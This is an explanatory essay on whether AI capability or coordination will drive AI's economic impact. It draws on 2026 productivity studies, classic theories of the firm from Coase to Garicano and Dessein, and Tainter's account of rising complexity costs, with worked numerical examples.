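# Coordination or capability: which will drive the economic impact of advanced AI

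## What it means for capability or coordination to drive AI's impact

Advanced artificial intelligence could raise economic output through both capability and coordination. Capability, or competence, is how well one agent, human or AI, does a task on its own. AI systems can do single tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. Coordination is how well the members of a group fit their work together. AI systems can make this easier for many workers, reducing delays and mistakes. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which will change the economy more.

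The disagreement is mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) derives growth, wages and unemployment from possible paths of AI capability. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and output grows by 15 percent a year.

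Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Organizing Intelligence* that organizations, not single agents, compete in an economy, so testing one agent alone misses much of what matters. In a note on the work, Imas called the solo agent "the wrong economic object" and suggested that the visible transformation may come from better coordination, which most benchmarks do not yet measure.

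### Why the question came up in 2026

By late 2026 AI had helped to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, but most companies looked much as they had before. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives in several industries describe a few teams of two or three people becoming ten to a hundred times more productive. Their companies have not boomed as a result, and have instead seen infighting and arguments about how to run a firm in which three people can do a department's work. These are executives' impressions, not measurements. Mollick attributes the gap to AI remaining a "single-player technology". A company that gives each of its 10,000 employees a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts but gains no advantage as an organization.

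The national statistics are less flat than that suggests. US output per hour outside farming rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. The annual rate for the third quarter was 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020, though one quarter is weak evidence. In the information sector, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, as the FRED Blog showed in *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). A broader rise in productivity may be starting, but it is still far below 15 percent.

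Coordination is not necessarily the missing piece, because firms may just not be using AI much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI. A firm that does not use AI gains nothing from it, however well its people work together. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, similarly told Feng (2026) in *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* that most firms have not applied AI at scale. He said that perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a great deal, while some are less productive for now because they have hired people to explore a technology they have not yet mastered.

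In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) argues that existing models are already enough to transform large parts of the economy, and that slow human systems stand in the way. Whether this slowness is a coordination problem depends on how the term is defined. A firm has a coordination problem if it has bought the software but its finished projects are waiting on its legal department, whereas a firm that has not bought the software has an adoption problem.

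### A product and the people who make it

A company that makes a scheduling program for hospitals might employ a nurse who knows how a ward fills its shifts, a lawyer who knows the rules on working hours, several programmers who write the software and a technical writer who documents it. None of them could make the product alone. They have *dispersed knowledge*, which is useful in combination but divided among different people. Some of it is also *tacit knowledge*, which its holder can use but cannot easily write down or pass on. The nurse can see at a glance that a rota will fail on Sunday night, but may be unable to give the programmers a rule for spotting this.

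How well a programmer writes code alone from a clear brief depends on capability. The same is true of an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. *Coordination costs* are the time, errors and conflicts of interest that arise when a company divides work. For example, a nurse explains a rule, a programmer builds something slightly different, and a writer documents a feature that the programmers dropped last week.

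Coordination tends to get harder as a group grows. Imas and colleagues give the example of a software team. Two people working side by side can keep the whole design in mind and fix a mismatch immediately. Twenty people in subteams spend more of their time in meetings, lose information at each handoff, and begin to pursue their subteam's goals instead of the product's. Imas and colleagues attribute these problems to limits on human attention and memory, the loss of tacit knowledge when one person summarizes it for another, and people's concern for their own careers.

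Companies use managers to coordinate staff, but managers have limits too. The number of people one manager directly supervises is the *span of control*. If a manager at the scheduling company can supervise seven people, 49 staff need seven managers and a director above them, and each layer is one more place where a message can go wrong. The company can also buy some of the work from outside, such as a security audit. It then incurs a *transaction cost*, the cost of using a market, which here means the cost of finding an auditor, agreeing on terms and enforcing them.

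*Coordination capacity* is how well a group keeps its output per member up as it grows. In its simplest form it comes down to one number. If $n$ people produce

$$Y = A\,n^{\gamma},$$

then $A$ is what one person produces alone and $\gamma$ is the *scaling exponent*, the power to which group size must be raised to give total output. With $\gamma = 1$ ten people produce ten times as much as one. With $\gamma = 0.8$ they produce only 6.3 times as much, and each added member contributes less than the one before. Above 1, every newcomer makes the others more productive.

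Capability enters this formula through $A$, and doubling $A$ doubles output for a group of any size. Coordination enters through $\gamma$, and its effect depends on group size. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.9 does nothing for a person working alone, adds about 26 percent to the output of ten people, and doubles the output of a thousand. Imas and colleagues make the same distinction, in which competence shifts the level of productivity and coordination governs how productivity changes with size.

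### Three things called coordination

Writers on AI use the word to mean at least three different things.

*Team coordination* is work among people, which AI may make easier. An assistant could turn the nurse's remarks into a specification that the programmers can use, or keep a manager informed about twenty people instead of seven. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models AI as lowering coordination costs inside the firm and letting each manager supervise more people. In its simulations, the pay gap between managers and workers widens in every case, although inequality across the economy falls where lower coordination costs create many more jobs. According to One Useful Thing's *Making AI Work*, some companies have moved software engineers from a central IT department into teams with marketing staff and subject experts, and with AI such teams can build in days what would have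 taken months of coordination across departments. Because the companies changed their tools and organization together, the example cannot show how much each contributed.

*Agent coordination* means AI agents working with each other. A *multi-agent system* consists of several AI agents that work on one task and exchange information. For example, the scheduling company might have a hundred artificial programmers that divide up the code. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may arrive through societies of such agents rather than as a single mind. Imas and colleagues are also referring to agents when they write about AI that coordinates better than people. Copies of one model could all pursue the same objective and could hand over their complete working state,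 whereas the nurse can give only a summary. Imas and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether AI agents will coordinate well enough to escape diminishing returns.

*Market coordination* means dealings between firms. AI might lower transaction costs by finding the security auditor, comparing offers and drafting the contract. Imas and colleagues distinguish this from their own subject, coordination inside an organization. The two can have opposite effects on a firm's size. If outside auditors become cheaper to find and hire, the scheduling company has a reason to buy more from outside and employ fewer people, but it has a reason to grow if its own staff or agents become easier to coordinate.

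Evidence about one of these kinds of coordination is not evidence about the others. Suppose an experiment shows that an AI assistant halves the time the nurse and the programmers spend in meetings. That result doesn't show whether a hundred agents can split a large program between them without breaking it. If they can, it may be because they share a written codebase and can check their work against a test. The nurse's feel for a bad rota isn't written down and has no such test, so the agents' success may not carry over to rotas. An agent that negotiates well with auditors may be useless for reducing meetings or for dividing up a program.

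Some cases don't fit neatly under either capability or coordination. Several AI companies now offer an AI that joins a team's chat channel as a colleague. Mollick, whose own team uses one, found that it took orders from everyone and that its role was unclear to everyone, including the AI. Such models can solve the task they are given but still fail to recognize who is entitled to decide what. They combine high capability with poor coordination, which adds to the coordination costs of the people around them.

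### What "driver" can mean

In the formula above, output is the product of two terms, so asking which one causes it is a bit like asking whether length or width causes the area of a field. The question makes sense only if it is about changes. Suppose one person's output is 1, and measure the output of a team of ten relative to its starting level. Doubling capability adds 1.00, and raising the scaling exponent from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.26. Doing both adds 1.52, which is 0.26 more than the sum of the separate gains, and this extra can't be attributed to either change alone.

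Even when the question is about changes, people may mean different things by "the driver". A historian would want to know which change accounts for more of the growth over some period. A manager with money to spend would want to know which improvement would bring the highest return next. Someone who forecasts the shape of the economy may want to know what a particular outcome requires. In the illustrative economy of Imas and colleagues, for instance, more competence raises output per worker but does not change the most productive firm size, and only better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile. Someone could accept that result and still think that competence will account for most of the growth.

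A small calculation shows how much the historian's and the manager's answers can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that a new version of the scheduling program takes 100 days, with 30 spent on coordination (meetings, explanations, waiting, repairing misunderstandings) and 70 on individual work.

| Change | Coordination, days | Individual work, days | Total, days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
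| None | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1 |
| Individual work 10 times faster | 30 | 7 | 37 | 2.7 |
| Coordination halved | 15 | 70 | 85 | 1.18 |
| Both | 15 | 7 | 22 | 4.5 |

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 70 of individual work and 30 of coordination. Halving coordination saves 15 days, which makes the project only 1.18 times faster. Once individual work is ten times faster, saving the same 15 days shortens the project from 37 days to 22, a speed-up of 1.68. The saving has a larger effect because the project is already much shorter. The part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole job can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coordination still takes 30 days, even instantaneous individual work could not make the project more than 3.3 times faster.

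The more capability grows, the more coordination matters at the margin. In this example, once individual work is about 2.3 times faster than at the start, it takes 30 days, the same as coordination. Beyond that point, cutting coordination time by one percent saves more time than cutting individual work time by one percent. When individual work is ten times faster than at the start, the cut in coordination time saves more than four times as much.

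Capability is still the larger cause. Of the 78 days that the company saves, 63 come from faster individual work and 15 from better coordination. Measuring the gain as a speed-up instead of days saved gives the same ranking, whichever change comes first. If capability improves first, it contributes a factor of 2.7 and coordination contributes 1.68. If coordination improves first, it contributes 1.18 and capability contributes 3.9. A manager who then spends the whole budget on coordination is still right to do so, even though capability produced most of the gain.

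The example compares a tenfold improvement in individual work with only a halving of coordination time, but even eliminating coordination would make this project only 1.43 times faster. The result reverses if coordination takes 70 days and individual work takes 30. A tenfold gain in individual work then makes the project 1.37 times faster, while halving coordination time makes it 1.54 times faster. Which improvement matters more therefore depends largely on how real organizations divide their time between the two.

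The calculation also assumes that neither kind of time changes when the other does, which is probably its weakest point. Faster individual work can increase coordination time, as when three people produce more projects than the legal department can review. If coordination rose from 30 days to 60 while individual work fell to 7, the project would take 67 days and most of the gain would be lost.

Gains in capability can also look like gains in coordination. With a capable AI, one programmer might draft the documentation and check the rules on working hours without waiting for the writer or the lawyer. Suppose that this cuts coordination from 30 days to 10, along with the tenfold gain in individual work. The project now takes 17 days, and anyone comparing the schedules would attribute 20 of the 83 days saved to better coordination. But the company saved those 20 days because each person can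 do more alone, which means fewer handoffs, and not because people got better at working together. To separate the two drivers, a researcher has to change one while holding the other constant, for example by giving the same AI to people working alone and to people working in teams, or by having the same agents work together under different arrangements.

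## How economists explained the limits of organizations, 1937 to 2014

Economists can easily improve coordination in a mathematical model without changing capability, or the reverse. They were building such models long before anyone applied them to AI. They wanted to explain why some work is done inside firms and some is arranged through markets, and why firms that gain from dividing labor among specialists do not keep growing until one firm does everything.

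### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

Economists in the 1930s usually described the economy as a system coordinated by prices, in which workers move to industries where they can earn more. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that inside a company, a workman changes departments because somebody orders him to. He wanted to explain why managers, rather than prices, sometimes coordinate work. Specialists' need for someone to bring their work together is not a sufficient explanation, since prices already do that.

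Coase's answer was what economists now call transaction costs, mainly the cost of discovering prices and making a separate contract for each exchange. Long-term contracts avoid some of these costs, but the longer a contract runs, the harder it is to specify in advance what the buyer will want. An employment contract avoids this problem by leaving the details open. The scheduling company could pay its nurse by the question, but it is cheaper to pay a salary in return for the nurse's agreement to follow directions within certain limits.

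Coase also explained why one firm doesn't do everything, even though firms save these costs. He thought that as a firm takes on more transactions, organizing gets more expensive and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to use people and materials. Both problems get worse when the work is spread over a wider area or becomes more varied. The firm therefore stops growing when handling one more transaction itself would cost as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to handle it.

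Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms because they made it cheaper to organize work at a distance. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also lower the cost of using markets. If the telephone lowered that cost by more than it lowered the cost of organizing, firms would shrink. Coase's theory therefore identifies which two costs to compare when considering a new technology, but it doesn't predict which will fall more.

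### Knowledge, attention and the number of links

Coase left open why organizing is costly. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a critique of central planning, gave part of the answer. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and much of it concerns particular places and moments. It goes out of date quickly and is lost when turned into statistics, so a planner cannot collect it all, however good the planner's calculations. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users economize without needing to know why. Hayek was writing about whole economies, but a firm's head office also plans, on a smaller scale, and it has no internal price for most of what its staff know.

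Even knowledge that people can write down is useless until somebody reads it. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, observed in 1971 that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". On this view, sending more reports to the head office may not help, because the people there lack the time to read them.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described how the demand for attention grows with headcount in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If every member of a team of $n$ people has to coordinate with every other member, the number of links between them is

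$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

A team of five has 10 links between pairs of members, a team of 20 has 190 and a team of 100 has 4,950. If each link takes half an hour a week from both people, each member of a team of 20 spends nine and a half hours a week on coordination. In a team of 81, each member spends 40 hours, which leaves no time in a normal working week to write software. Brooks also noted that experienced staff have to stop work to train newcomers, and concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

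The formula is a worst case, since most large organizations do not need everyone to talk to everyone. If each person reports only to a manager, 20 people need 19 links instead of 190. But managers' attention then becomes the bottleneck. Brooks favored a different solution, borrowed from the programmer Harlan Mills, in which one very able programmer does the central work and the rest of a small team supports that person. Here capability substitutes for coordination, because people need fewer meetings when one person understands the whole design.

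### The best size of a team

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) put the gains from specialization and the costs of coordination into one equation. Adam Smith had argued that the size of the market limits how far workers specialize. Becker and Murphy thought that coordination costs usually stop specialization before market size does. England had several pin factories like the one Smith described. If only the size of the market limited specialization, they would have had reason to merge and specialize further, but they did not.

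In the model, a team must perform a continuous range of tasks, all of them necessary. The workers start out identical and divide the range equally, so each member of a team of $n$ covers $1/n$ of it. Workers split their time between learning the skills for their tasks and using them. A worker with a narrower share has more hours for each task, and so gains more from learning it. Output per worker before coordination costs is therefore $b\,n^{\theta}$, where $b$ is what one person produces alone and $\theta$ measures how strongly time spent learning a task raises productivity at it. Better technology and more general knowledge raise $b$.

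Against this stands a cost per worker of $\lambda n^{\beta}$. Becker and Murphy include misleading messages and breakdowns between tasks, but also conflicts of interest. People shirk more when their share of the output is smaller, and a specialist whom nobody else can replace may hold the team up for better terms. Net output per worker is

$$y(n) = b\,n^{\theta} - \lambda\,n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \theta > 0.$$

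Because $\beta$ exceeds $\theta$, costs eventually outgrow the gains. The figures below use $\theta = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$, $b = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Setting $\beta = 1$ makes each worker's cost proportional to team size, roughly as in Brooks's count, where each member has $n-1$ links.

| Team size | Output per worker before coordination | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
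| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

To find the best size in general, set the derivative of $y$ to zero:

$$\theta b\,n^{\theta-1} = \beta\lambda\,n^{\beta-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^{*} = \left(\frac{\theta b}{\beta\lambda}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}.$$

At this size the coordination cost is the fraction $\theta/\beta$ of output before coordination. Substituting gives

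$$y^{*} = \left(1-\frac{\theta}{\beta}\right) b\,(n^{*})^{\theta} = k\; b^{\,\beta/(\beta-\theta)}\;\lambda^{-\theta/(\beta-\theta)},$$

where $k$ depends only on $\theta$ and $\beta$. In the example, $n^{*} = (5/0.5)^2 = 100$ and $y^{*} = 50$.

| Change | Net output per worker, team kept at 100 | Best team size | Net output per worker at best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| $\lambda$ halved | 75 | 400 | 100 |
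| $b$ doubled | 150 | 400 | 200 |
| $\lambda$ cut by three quarters | 87.5 | 1,600 | 200 |

Doubling what a person can do alone adds 150 to net output per worker, while halving the cost of coordination adds 50. Coordination costs would have to fall by three quarters to match the gain from doubling. This ranking holds for any values of the parameters. Raising $b$ by one percent adds one percent of output before coordination costs, and lowering $\lambda$ by one percent saves one percent of the coordination cost. The first gain is larger because a team is worth having only if its output exceeds its coordination cost. In the formula for $y^{*}$, the exponent on $b$ is always one larger than the size of the exponent on $\lambda$.

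Half of the gain from easier coordination also depends on reorganizing. If the team stays at 100 people, halving $\lambda$ raises net output only to 75, and even if coordination used up no output, net output would be at most 100. A firm that does reorganize grows until coordination again takes the fraction $\theta/\beta$ of output, which is half in this example. The share of the week that people spend in meetings is therefore a poor measure of how well a firm coordinates.

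This favors capability as the driver less than it seems, because the ranking depends on the assumption that the coordination cost $\lambda n^{\beta}$ stays the same when workers become more productive. Much of the real cost is working time, and an hour in a meeting displaces more output when workers are more productive. Suppose that coordination takes up time, so that net output is $b(n^{\theta} - \mu n^{\beta})$. Then doubling $b$ doubles net output and leaves the best team size unchanged, as in the illustrative economy of Imas and colleagues. Halving $\mu$ multiplies net output by $2^{\theta/(\beta-\theta)}$. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the two improvements raise net output equally, and with any larger $\theta$, the improvement in coordination raises it more.

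The effect of better coordination also depends on whether it lowers $\lambda$ or $\beta$. Halving $\lambda$ halves coordination costs at every team size. A new way of organizing might instead lower $\beta$, so that costs grow more slowly as the team expands. In Becker and Murphy's version, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.9 raises the best team size from 100 to about 410 and net output from 50 to about 90, whereas a 10 percent increase in $b$ raises net output only to 60.5.

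Becker and Murphy supported their theory with examples rather than estimates. Most pediatricians do not specialize in particular childhood diseases, because parents often do not know what is wrong and would have to visit several doctors. Pediatricians do specialize in diseases such as cancer, where diagnosis and treatment require a great deal of knowledge. In the nineteenth century probably no more than 15 percent of physicians were specialists, compared with more than 75 percent in the United States by the time of the article. In the model, growth in medical knowledge, easier coordination, or both could explain this increase. Becker and Murphy conceded that market size could also explain many of their examples.

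Growth statistics do not separate the causes either. In the numerical example, if $b$ grows by 2 percent a year and $\lambda$ falls by 2 percent, net output per worker grows by about 6 percent, of which 4 points come from $b$ and 2 from $\lambda$. Standard growth accounting has no entry for coordination costs, so, as Becker and Murphy noted, the 2 points from $\lambda$ would be combined with the effect of better technology in the residual, the part of growth that measured inputs do not explain.

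The two causes also reinforce each other. More general knowledge makes larger teams of specialists worthwhile, and larger teams raise the return on further learning. Hayek took the scattered knowledge of an economy more or less as given, but people acquire specialized knowledge only if they expect to use it. Easier coordination gives them more reason to specialize, so it can leave an economy with more dispersed knowledge than before.

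A "team" in this model can span many firms. For example, a company that supplies car doors to General Motors is part of the team that makes the car. The parameter $\lambda$ therefore covers both the cost of meetings inside a firm and the cost of contracts between firms. In the model, lower coordination costs allow more specialization, but the model does not determine whether the specialists will work for one employer, which was Coase's question.

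### Who handles the hard problems

In Becker and Murphy's model, all workers have the same rank. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains ranks as a way to reduce how much workers have to learn. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to a manager who has learned to solve those. A worker who learned to solve the rare problems would seldom use that knowledge, but a manager who takes questions from many workers can use it all day.

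Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give a simplified version with two ranks. Arrange the problems from the most common, at 0, to the rarest, at 1. A worker who learns everything up to the point $z$ can solve a share $F(z)$ of the problems that come up, and asks about the rest. Learning costs the worker $a$ per unit of the scale. If answering every one of a worker's problems would take the fraction $h$ of a manager's time, then answering only the hard ones takes $h(1-F(z))$, and the span of control is

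$$s = \frac{1}{h\,(1-F(z))}.$$

The firm chooses $z$ by weighing the cost of teaching workers a little more against the managers' time this would save. When learning becomes easier, the firm teaches workers more, so they ask fewer questions and each manager can supervise more workers. When each question takes less of a manager's time, the firm teaches workers less and relies more on managers. Workers then ask more questions, so the span may widen or narrow.

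Suppose problems become steadily rarer along the scale, reaching zero frequency at 1. Learning the whole scale would cost a worker 0.2 units of output, a manager costs 1 unit, and $h$ is 0.2. The last column of the table assumes the same span at every level of a firm with 6,400 workers.

| Case | Problems workers solve themselves | Span of control | Layers of managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 20 | 3 |
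| Workers' learning cost halved | 94% | 80 | 2 |
| Answering takes a quarter less time | 56% | 15 | 4 |

With these invented numbers, easier learning makes the firm flatter and faster communication makes it taller. The direction of the first result is general, but faster communication does not always make a firm taller. If workers could not change what they know, for example, faster answers would only let each manager supervise more people. If answering took no time at all, one manager could serve any number of workers. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* rules this out by assuming that consequential decisions always take some of a manager's time.

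This complicates the choice between capability and coordination, because a single tool can make both learning and communication easier. An AI assistant that answers a junior employee's technical questions works like easier learning, and lets the employee make more decisions. One that keeps a manager informed about every project works like easier communication, and shifts decisions to the manager.

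In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a model of this kind to data on the earnings and organization of US lawyers. They estimated that hierarchy raises the industry's production by at least 30 percent, compared with what it would be if lawyers in the same office did not divide work by difficulty. The figure depends on the model being right, since nobody observed the same lawyers working both ways.

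### A test in about a thousand manufacturing firms

In a paper published in its final form in 2014, Bloom and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of technology have different effects. They begin with ambassadors, who once had to decide matters of war and peace alone because asking their government took too long, and who lost that power when communication became faster. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose and treat many complaints that once required a physician, because they have better access to information.

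The data cover about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided their own tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. Bloom and colleagues matched the answers to a commercial database of the software each firm used.

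The paper uses two kinds of software as proxies for easier access to information. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and finance into one system that managers can consult. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing software helps factory workers solve production problems. The paper uses internal networks linking a firm's sites, which it calls intranets, as a proxy for easier communication.

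Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP, and less autonomy by almost the same amount in firms with intranets, after controlling for industry, country, firm size, education and several other characteristics. Design and manufacturing software was associated with more autonomy for workers and a wider span of control for the plant manager. Intranets were associated with less autonomy for workers, but this result was not statistically significant in the main estimates.

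To judge the size of these effects, Bloom and colleagues calculated what would happen if each technology became 60 percent more common, which is the gap between Europe and the United States in computing and communications capital per hour worked. ERP use would rise from 34 percent of firms to about 54 percent, and plant managers' autonomy would rise by 0.038 standard deviations. The same proportional increase in intranets would lower their autonomy by 0.040 standard deviations. A 60 percent increase in design and manufacturing software would raise workers' autonomy by 1.6 percent and the plant manager's span by 0.4 percent. The paper calls the ERP effect substantial because it would take a 38 percent increase in the share of graduates on the staff to match it. But 0.038 standard deviations is a very small shift, and the comparison is mainly evidence that education is also weakly related to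 autonomy in these data.

Firms choose their own software, so a firm that already trusted its plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues tried to deal with this by using firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, is based. Firms nearby adopted ERP more often, for reasons that presumably have little to do with how they divide decisions. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of leased lines. Both methods gave larger effects in the expected direction. But distance and price predicted adoption less strongly than the researchers would have liked, and when they estimated both effects together, only the ERP effect was significant, at the 10 percent level.

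The study also tested another explanation, that these technologies help managers in different units coordinate directly. If so, both ERP and intranets should make plant managers less dependent on headquarters, but intranets made them more dependent. The results were also no different in multinationals, in firms active in several industries, or where the plant and headquarters were in separate places, although coordination should matter more in those cases. This is fairly good evidence that intranets mainly made it easier to refer decisions upward. It is weaker evidence about ERP, which should give plant managers more autonomy under either explanation. The study cannot show which technology added more to output, because it measured who makes decisions and not how much the firm produces.

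### When better communication shrinks an organization

In Becker and Murphy's model, easier coordination always makes the best team larger. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2013) reaches a different result by allowing for two ways of coordinating, which James March and Herbert Simon distinguished in 1958. People can follow a plan agreed in advance, which needs little communication but prevents them from reacting to news. Or they can react to what they see and tell the others, which takes up the others' attention.

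In the 2016 version of the paper, Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) give each of $n$ people one task and some local news that only that person sees. Let $\phi$ be the importance of adapting a task to its news, $\kappa$ the cost of a mismatch with each other task, and $r$ the probability that a colleague learns what the person has done. The best response to the news, as a fraction of full adaptation, is

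$$\alpha = \frac{\phi}{\phi + \kappa\,(n-1)(1-r)}.$$

In a team of ten people with $\phi = \kappa = 1$, someone whom the others ignore should respond to only a tenth of the news, because any larger change would catch nine colleagues unprepared. If the others pay enough attention that $r = 0.9$, the right response rises to just over half. People who receive attention can therefore take more initiative, which makes it more useful to pay attention to them.

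Scarce attention is best concentrated on a few tasks. Suppose the ten people have enough meeting time to give a colleague a 99 percent chance of understanding one task. If they share the time equally, each person responds to about 15 percent of the news, and the ten responses add up to 1.50. If two tasks share all the time, their owners respond to 53 percent each and the other eight people respond to 10 percent each, for a total of 1.85, the highest possible. Profit in the model rises in proportion to this total, so the organization should let two people lead and have the rest mostly follow the plan, even though all ten tasks are equally important. With twice as much effective meeting time, the best number of leaders rises to three.

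Better communication affects an organization's size once tasks can share fixed costs, such as a distribution network, so that a larger organization saves money. When communication is poor, people can't react to much, and a large firm that follows a fixed plan does well. Better communication makes it worthwhile to react to news, but each reaction has to be coordinated with every other task. That is easier with fewer tasks, so a smaller and more flexible firm can be the better choice. Dessein and colleagues wrote in 2013 that improvements in communication may make organizations smaller. By 2016 they called the effect on size ambiguous, with large firms doing best when communication is poor and smaller ones often doing best at intermediate levels.

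The result is theoretical, and Dessein and colleagues do not estimate how often real firms are in the range where better communication would shrink them. But it does show that firm size is not a simple test of coordination. A company that cuts its staff after adopting AI may be doing so because each person can do more alone, or because communication has improved so much that the company can give up the savings of being large.

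## Tainter on the rising cost of complexity, and how the argument is applied to AI

In the economists' models, a firm stops growing when more coordination would cost more than it brings in. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that whole societies often keep growing past that point. His book *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) set out to explain why states such as the western Roman Empire fell apart. Other writers have since applied his argument to AI and reached opposite conclusions.

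### How complexity stops paying

Tainter defines a society's complexity as the number of different parts it has, such as occupations, ranks and offices, and the amount of control needed to hold them together. By his definition, a society collapses when it loses much of an established level of complexity within a few decades.

Tainter starts from the premise that societies add complexity to solve problems. A kingdom that suffers raids might create a standing army, then a tax office to pay the army, then inspectors to watch the tax office. Each addition takes energy and labor, because soldiers and inspectors do not grow their own food. Before fossil fuels, farmers therefore had to work harder or keep less of what they grew.

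The extra benefit of each addition also tends to fall. People try the easy solutions first, so later ones take more resources and achieve less, and a larger organization takes more effort to hold together. Eventually an addition can do harm, because the taxes that pay for it reduce production. Suppose a state's first 50 officials bring benefits worth 75, the next 50 add 25, and the 50 after that take 25 away. With 150 officials, the state gets the same total benefit as it did with 50 but pays three times as many salaries.

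Tainter thought that complex societies can rarely stop adding complexity at the best point, because new problems keep arising and societies usually respond by creating another office or regiment. A densely settled population cannot scatter when food runs short, as small groups of hunter-gatherers can.

A society with falling returns can fail in two ways. It may have used up its reserves maintaining itself, and so collapse after an invasion or bad harvest it could once have survived. Or its regions and taxpayers may decide they would do better alone and stop supporting it. Societies can delay failure by finding a new source of energy, which before industry usually meant conquest. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, Tainter (1996) extended the argument to modern problems such as global change, and concluded that systems for solving problems collapse unless their energy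 supplies grow.

### The late Roman state

Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the Macedonian treasury and could stop taxing themselves. Annexing Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey raised it to 340 million after conquering Syria in 63 BC. But Rome could plunder a conquered territory only once, and then had to pay for its garrisons and governors every year. Expansion largely ended under Augustus, who died in AD 14. Most of the remaining neighbors were too strong to conquer, like the Persians, or too poor to be worth conquering.

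From then on, the empire had to meet its costs mainly from each year's harvest. This usually covered ordinary spending but not emergencies, so emperors put less silver in the coins. The denarius was about 92 percent silver under Nero and 58 percent under Septimius Severus (193–211). Annual army pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 400 under Severus, but those 400 coins held only as much silver as about 233 pure coins of the same weight. By the 260s, a later coin officially worth two denarii contained less than 5 percent silver.

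The Roman Empire nearly broke up between 235 and 284, and the emperor Diocletian saved it by making its government and army larger and more complicated. The army had just over 300,000 men before the crisis and about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Diocletian divided power among four rulers, each with a court and staff, and the bureaucracy may have doubled in size. Farmers paid for this through a land tax that did not vary with the harvest and was owed even on land nobody farmed. Under Valens, who ruled from 364 to 378, between a third and a half of the farmland in some provinces was abandoned.

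Tainter blames taxes for the abandoned farmland, after considering three other explanations. Exhausted soil cannot explain why Egypt, where the Nile renewed the soil every year, lost as much farmland as other provinces. Labor was short, but some owners abandoned estates that still had workers. The provinces that suffered most from raids did not always lose the most land.

The best evidence for the theory is probably what happened after the western empire fell. The Germanic kingdoms that replaced it resisted invaders more successfully, with smaller armies and administrations. North Africa grew richer under the Vandals, and poorer again when the emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes. These outcomes are what one would expect if the empire had reached the position of the state with 150 officials.

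However, little of the extra cost was coordination cost in the sense used for firms. Tainter estimates that the enlarged civil administration cost about as much as two or three additional legions, and the army had 33 legions even before the crisis. Most of the money went on soldiers, because the empire's enemies had become more dangerous. Tainter counts an army as part of a society's complexity, so complexity can become more expensive even when the administration works as well as before. The cost of solving problems may therefore rise because people are working together less well, or just because the problems are harder.

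### Inventors, patents and computer chips

The same ambiguity affects the modern evidence, most of which concerns research. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used US patent records to ask whether innovation still yields as much as it used to. Tainter told McKenzie (2025) in *Fragile, impermanent things* that patents per inventor fell by about 22 percent in the three researchers' database of about three million patents from 1974 to 2012. In Gilbert's *The End of Invention?*, Tainter predicts that, barring unforeseen developments, innovation will become "either unproductive or unaffordable".

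The patents-per-inventor figure shows that teams have grown, but not how much work a patent takes. Tainter describes patents per inventor as the converse of the number of people it takes to produce a patent. If teams grow by 28 percent, patents per inventor fall by 22 percent, even if every inventor contributes to as many patents a year as before.

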